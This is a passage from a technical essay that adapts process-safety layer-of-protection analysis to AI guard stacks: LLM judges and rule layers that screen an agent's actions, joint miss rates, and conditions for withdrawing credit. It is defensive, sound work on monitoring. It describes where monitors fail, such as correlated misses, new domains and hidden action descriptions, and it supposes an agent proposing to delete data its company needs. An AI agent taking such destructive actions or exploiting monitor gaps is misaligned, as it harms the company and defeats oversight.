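Bridges and colleagues report that some companies split one safety function into two to claim a lower PFD. The function has two sensors, either of which can trigger a shutdown, two valves, either of which can carry it out, and one logic solver between them. The companies list it as two functions, each with one sensor, one valve and the shared logic solver. Suppose a sensor fails on 2 per cent of demands, a valve on 3 per cent and the logic solver on 0.5 per cent. Each listed function then has a PFD of about 0.054, and multiplying the two gives 0.003. The correct PFD for the whole system, treated as one function, is about 0.006, and causes that disable both sensors or both valves would raise it further.

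By the same reasoning, a model's refusals and a guard that reads the same conversation would share one credit. The initiating event is then the arrival of a harmful request, not the model's harmful answer. This credit needs evidence from an end-to-end test that measures how often harmful requests lead to harmful answers with both running. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran this kind of test when they attacked an assembled stack.

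In the example, 40 of 10,000 requests get through, so the model and guard together have a measured factor of 250. If the analyst may credit the pair with a factor of only 10, the worksheet predicts 25 times too many harmful answers. A single combined credit is still useful where nobody can separate the model's contribution from the guard's, as with a probe that reads the model's activations. But an analyst who starts from the 100 requests that the model answered has already used its refusals to lower the initiating event frequency, so claiming a factor of 10 for model and guard together would count those refusals twice.

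### Partial credit for partly dependent layers

Safety engineers have published methods for analyzing layers that are not fully independent but still provide some protection. *Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent* (2008), a conference paper for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, covers layers that have separate components but share a utility such as electricity, share part of an instrument loop, or stand where one fire could reach them all. It models each case with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it. Jin and Summers, using a long-distance gas pipeline as their example, distinguish dependent layers, which share a component, from pseudo-independent layers, which share no component but are subject to common cause failure. They combine fault trees for the layers with an event tree, which starts at the initiating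 event and branches at each layer according to whether it works or fails.

Kenexis, a process-safety consultancy, explains why LOPA needs this help. LOPA represents only accidents in which several things all fail, a chain of "ands". A shared component adds an "or", because it can defeat both layers alone. If the shared component fails with probability s, and the separate parts of the two layers fail with probabilities a and b, then

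PFD of the pair = s + (1 − s) × a × b

The table applies this to two layers, each with a total PFD of 0.1. Only the part of that 0.1 from the shared component varies.

| PFD of the shared component | PFD of the pair | Factor for the pair | Factor that the second layer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.018 | 55 | 5.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.053 | 19 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 10 | 1 |

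Multiplying the PFDs would give a factor of 100 in every row, and crediting only one layer would give 10. The true factor is usually between the two, as Jin and Summers argue.

Pseudo-independent layers have no shared part to point to, so the fault tree needs an event for the common cause itself. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using FTA*, draw it beside the sensors' independent failures, with either enough to disable the group. For two similar layers with a PFD of p and a beta factor of β, this gives

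PFD of the pair ≈ β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

*Simplified formulae for complex architectures* (Groot, 2025) calculates the combined PFD of two different valves in series by adding a multiple of the product of their PFDs to β times the PFD of the better valve. If engineers test both valves on the same day, the multiple is 4/3, because hidden faults build up in both between tests and the valves are most likely to have failed together just before the next test. A classifier's misses do not build up like this, so the product needs no multiplier.

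Yang's counts also give estimates of β. Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5 per cent of dangerous actions and jointly missed 5.2 per cent, so β is (0.052 − 0.011) / 0.105, or about 0.39, near the top of the range Littlewood cites for hardware. For Opus and the rule layer, the joint miss rate of 1.25 per cent is slightly below the product of their separate miss rates, so the estimate of β is zero, although the upper confidence limit allows about 0.11.

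AIChE's *Supporting LOPA with Fault Tree Analysis* (2024) describes a butane storage sphere that uses one pair of level transmitters for control, alarms and the safety shutdown. An analyst using LOPA would give the shared transmitters no credit, while one using a fault tree could give them what the article describes as appropriate credit. Stack's *Evaluating non‐independent protection layers* (2009) gives examples in which control and safety systems that share inputs and outputs outperform systems with dedicated ones, provided the site manages the added complexity. One plausible reason is that a site can compare two shared sensors continuously and notice immediately if one sticks. A similar argument applies to guards that read a model's activations.

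The main problem for classifiers, even with a fault tree, is finding a value for s or β. Engineers can look up how often a level transmitter fails, but no table lists how often a disguised request gets past both a model and its guard, so an analyst has to count joint misses.

Engineers also tend to turn to fault trees when LOPA has given an unwelcome answer. For scenarios that are "difficult to close", *Analysis of a Complex Protection Scheme with Component Sharing between Protection Layers* recommends using LOPA to find the shared components, then modelling them with beta factors. This is legitimate, but an analyst who wants a lower risk estimate has a reason to choose a low beta factor.

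The strict and partial positions are closer than they look, because Bridges and colleagues also use a fault tree or event tree for dependent layers. A factor of 2.5 is below LOPA's tenfold minimum, so it can't be credited on a LOPA worksheet, but it can be used in an event tree.

### Ten, and more than ten

Two precedents support crediting a guard with a risk reduction factor of up to 10. IEC 61511 sets that limit for ordinary control systems, and Bridges's committee set the relief valve arrangement at a PFD of 0.1 until a site proved it was lower. Both concern equipment that engineers already understand, and neither makes 10 a default for classifiers. The guard that misses 40 of the model's 100 failures does not qualify for a factor of 10, because it reduces failures only by a factor of 2.5.

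To earn a risk reduction credit of 10, a guard's total probability of failure must stay below 10 per cent. That total is the upper confidence limit on its miss rate, measured on the model's own failures, plus the probabilities of outages, unrouted traffic and failed blocks. If the guard catches 29 failures out of 29, the upper limit on its miss rate is almost 10 per cent, which leaves almost no room for the other causes. Catching 59 out of 59 lowers the limit to just under 5 per cent and leaves about 5 percentage points for them.

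Suppliers of certified safety devices defend factors above 10, as do engineers who would accept extensive testing in place of part of the prescribed development process. A factor of 100 requires 299 demands without a failure and development to a functional-safety standard. A network that reads a few temperature sensors might meet both requirements, but none of the studies of AI guards described so far comes close to showing this for the guarded model's own failures.

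### Two destructive actions a year

Suppose a software agent proposes twice a year to delete data that its company needs, and the company will tolerate one such loss in 100 years, or 0.01 a year. The guards may then fail on at most 0.01 / 2, or 0.5 per cent, of these proposals. A real company would replace the assumed rate of two a year with a count from the agent's logs.

The table uses Yang's joint misses on 560 dangerous actions and counts a request for human review as a catch. The last column uses the upper ends of the 95 per cent confidence intervals, which are 13.4, 7.4, 2.6 and 1.3 per cent.

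| Guards | Actions missed | Miss rate | Losses a year | Losses a year at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 59 | 10.5% | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Opus and Haiku | 29 | 5.2% | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Opus and the rule layer | 7 | 1.25% | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| The rule layer and all four judges | 2 | 0.36% | 0.007 | 0.026 |

By the joint count, adding Haiku to Opus as a second judge cuts losses from 0.21 to 0.10 a year, a factor of 2. Multiplying their miss rates would instead give 2 × 0.105², or about 0.02 losses a year, a reduction by a factor of nearly 10.

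Adding the rule layer to Opus instead cuts the losses by a factor of 8.4, to 0.025. That factor comes from the 59 actions that Opus missed, of which the rule layer also missed 7. With so few cases, the true factor could be as low as about 4.

Only the full set of five guards meets the target, and only on the point estimate. At the upper limit, it would allow 0.026 losses a year. The target also leaves no room for operational gaps. If 1 per cent of the agent's commands never reach the guards, those commands alone cause 0.02 losses a year, and adding judges will not reduce that figure.

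If nobody acts on requests for review, Opus and Haiku both miss the same 35 actions, which gives 0.125 losses a year. The number missed by both Opus and the rule layer is still 7.

Suppose next that the company gives the agent access to its cloud services, which the rules were not written to cover. Yang's held-out collection has 87 dangerous cloud actions, and the rule layer missed 46 of them. The table compares each judge's misses with the rule layer's. Yang reports how many actions both the judge and the rule layer missed, and each judge's total misses can be calculated from his figures for multiplication-equivalent layers.

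| Judge | Actions the judge missed, of 87 | Of those, the rule layer also missed | Losses a year with the rule layer added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Haiku | 4 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Opus | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Sonnet | 3 | 3 | 0.07 |

Opus and the rule layer together still appear to allow only 0.02 losses a year, but all of that protection comes from Opus, because the rule layer missed the one action that Opus missed. The rule layer helped only Haiku. With one joint miss in 87 actions, the upper limit on the joint miss rate is about 6.2 per cent, which would mean 0.12 losses a year.

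The judges may also do worse on real cloud commands, because Yang removed the ambiguous cases from this collection. If Opus missed 10.5 per cent of them, as it did overall, and the rule layer independently missed 53 per cent, the two layers together would allow 0.11 losses a year, more than four times as many as in the familiar domain.

Taken separately, neither Opus nor the rule layer reaches the tenfold minimum, so neither earns credit in LOPA. The analyst can treat them as one layer and use their joint miss rate, which has an upper limit of 2.6 per cent in the familiar domain. If outages and routing errors let another 2 per cent of proposals through, the PFD is 1 − 0.974 × 0.98, or about 0.045. The pair then qualifies for the maximum credit of 10, and the analyst enters 2 / 10, or 0.2 losses a year, in the worksheet. An event tree could use the PFD of 0.045 directly, which gives 0.09 losses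 a year.

The LOPA result is 20 times the target, so the company has to reduce it by that factor in some other way. Backups that the agent has no permission to access would be enough if they restored the data at least 95 per cent of the time. Removing the agent's permission to delete data would eliminate the scenario.

### A camera behind a light curtain

In a hypothetical robot cell, a conventional interlock uses a light curtain to stop the arm when someone walks through it. The interlock fails on 1.1 per cent of demands. The plant adds a camera and a network that recognises people, with its own connection to the brakes. The camera is blind or frozen 1 per cent of the time, and the network misses 5 per cent of people when the camera works. The classifier layer's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is therefore 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05, or about 0.06.

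To save money, the plant later replaces the light curtain with a zone monitor, an ordinary program that stops the robot when anything crosses a line in the picture from the classifier's camera. The program itself fails on 0.1 per cent of demands, so the interlock's PFD is again 0.011.

| Interlock | PFD of the interlock alone | PFD with the classifier | Factor that the classifier adds |
|---|---|---|---|
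| Light curtain with its own sensor | 0.011 | 0.00065 | 17 |
| Zone monitor on the classifier's camera | 0.011 | 0.01005 | 1.1 |

If the interlock uses the light curtain, the classifier could get credit for a risk reduction factor of 10, provided the tests behind its 5 per cent miss rate are sound and nothing else links the two layers. If the interlock shares the classifier's camera, the classifier gets no credit. It is no worse at recognising people, but the interlock then fails mostly when the camera does, and the classifier can't detect people without the camera.

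The money would be better spent on checking the camera image. If the check detects nine in ten blind or frozen cameras and stops the robot, the zone monitor's PFD falls from 0.011 to 0.002 without a classifier. A second camera would also help, unless the same dust or glare affected both.

The same fault was involved in a fatal accident. Kenexis' *Recorded Webinars* includes "When the Level Interlock Shared the Failed Sensor", an analysis of a nitrogen release on 28 January 2021.

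### From test results to a dated credit

*Is It Really An Independent Protection Layer?* explains how to screen candidate layers and when a scenario needs an event tree or fault tree instead of LOPA. The steps below apply the same idea to a classifier.

1. Write down the scenario and its demand rate. If the demands come from people who search for the guard's misses, stop. The credit is none, and the record should give the testers' effort and findings instead.
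2. List everything the guard shares with the initiating event and with the other layers, including sensors, weights, servers and the written policy. If the initiating event is the failure of a part that the guard needs, the credit is none. If the guard shares a part with another layer, treat the two as one.
3. Run the guard on confirmed failures of the guarded model, or of the layer it backs up. Count joint misses on the same cases, and take the upper confidence limit.
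4. Add the share of demands lost to outages, time-outs, unrouted traffic and failed blocks.
5. If the total is below 0.1, enter a factor of 10. If it is 0.1 or more, enter no credit in LOPA, or use the measured rate in an event tree. Consider a larger factor only for a function that the company has developed to a functional-safety standard.
6. Set an expiry date, and list the events that withdraw the credit before then.

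Yang similarly recommends that a company first pick guards that use different mechanisms, then measure the assembled stack, because results for pairs of guards do not predict what the whole stack lets through.

The expiry date depends on how fast the miss rate drifts. If the PFD at the upper limit is 0.045 and the miss rate rises by one percentage point a month, the PFD reaches 0.1 after five and a half months, so the credit should last five months at most. An owner who has never measured drift has no basis for a long period, and a short one, such as three months, forces the first measurement.

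Changes to the system have to trigger withdrawal of the credit, because failures in service would take too long to show that it is no longer justified. At a true miss rate of 0.1, four or more misses in ten demands would happen only about one time in 80, so that result would also be good grounds for withdrawal. But the agent in the example produces two demands a year, so ten demands would take five years.

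Some changes that look trivial matter. When Yang's judges assessed one action per call instead of ten, about one verdict in ten changed. When Yang hid the human-written description of each action, DeepSeek's judge missed 7 of the 87 held-out actions (counting "review" as a miss). It missed none when he showed the descriptions. The entry for the agent in the example might read as follows.

| Entry | Value |
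|---|---|
| Credit | A factor of 10, shared by the rule layer and Opus |
| Covers | Deletion commands of the kinds in the test set |
| Basis | 7 joint misses in 560 actions, upper limit 2.6%, plus 2% for outages and routing |
| Expires | Five months after the test |
| Withdraw if the model changes | The agent or the judge runs on a new version, or the log names a model that nobody tested |
| Withdraw if the set-up changes | Someone edits the rules, the judge's instructions, the number of actions per call or the information the judge receives |
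| Withdraw if the work changes | The agent gains a new tool or starts work in a new domain |
| Withdraw if protection lapses | Someone finds a bypass, or more than 2% of commands turn out to have no verdict |

A real company could not copy Yang's counts into this entry, because they would be the kind of borrowed figure that Bridges and colleagues criticize. They also want a site to report a near miss whenever a demand reaches the last one or two layers or someone finds a layer in a failed state. They estimate that the industry reports about two near misses for each accident, when it should report between 20 and 100. For an agent, this means logging every destructive proposal that a guard stops, so that a measured rate can replace the assumed two a year.

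### Would it be better to leave the number out?

Some engineers would object that a number this fragile misleads people. On a worksheet, a guard's factor of 10 looks the same as a relief valve's, although the guard's may lapse with the next software update. Managers read the total without the conditions. The number is also open to manipulation. Bridges and colleagues describe analysts who, when a calculated frequency is too high, add modifying factors until it meets the target, even though many of the factors may not apply. Analysts can easily inflate a guard's credit in the same way, by choosing a favourable test set or an optimistic drift rate.

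People rely on the guard whether or not anyone writes down a number. A team that knows that two judges each block about 90 per cent of dangerous actions will readily multiply their effects and conclude that the pair cuts the number getting through by a factor of 90, when the measured factor is 19. That unwritten estimate has no expiry date, no list of conditions and no test behind it that an auditor could check. Littlewood and Strigini's defence of using probabilities for deliberate attacks applies here too.

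The reply is convincing when the written number is lower than the one people would otherwise assume. It is much weaker when the company uses the credit to remove another safeguard. If the company cancels its backups because a guard has a credited factor of 10, and that credit lapses when the agent moves to a new domain, the company has neither the credit nor the backups.

A company can avoid this by fixing some safeguards in advance, regardless of the calculated risk. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* gives instructions for LOPA but also sets fully automatic overfill protection at SIL 1 as the benchmark for large petrol tanks. An equivalent rule for agents would allow any agent that can delete data to work only where there are backups it cannot change or delete. The company could then use the guard's credit to show that it needed more protection, but not to justify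 having less.
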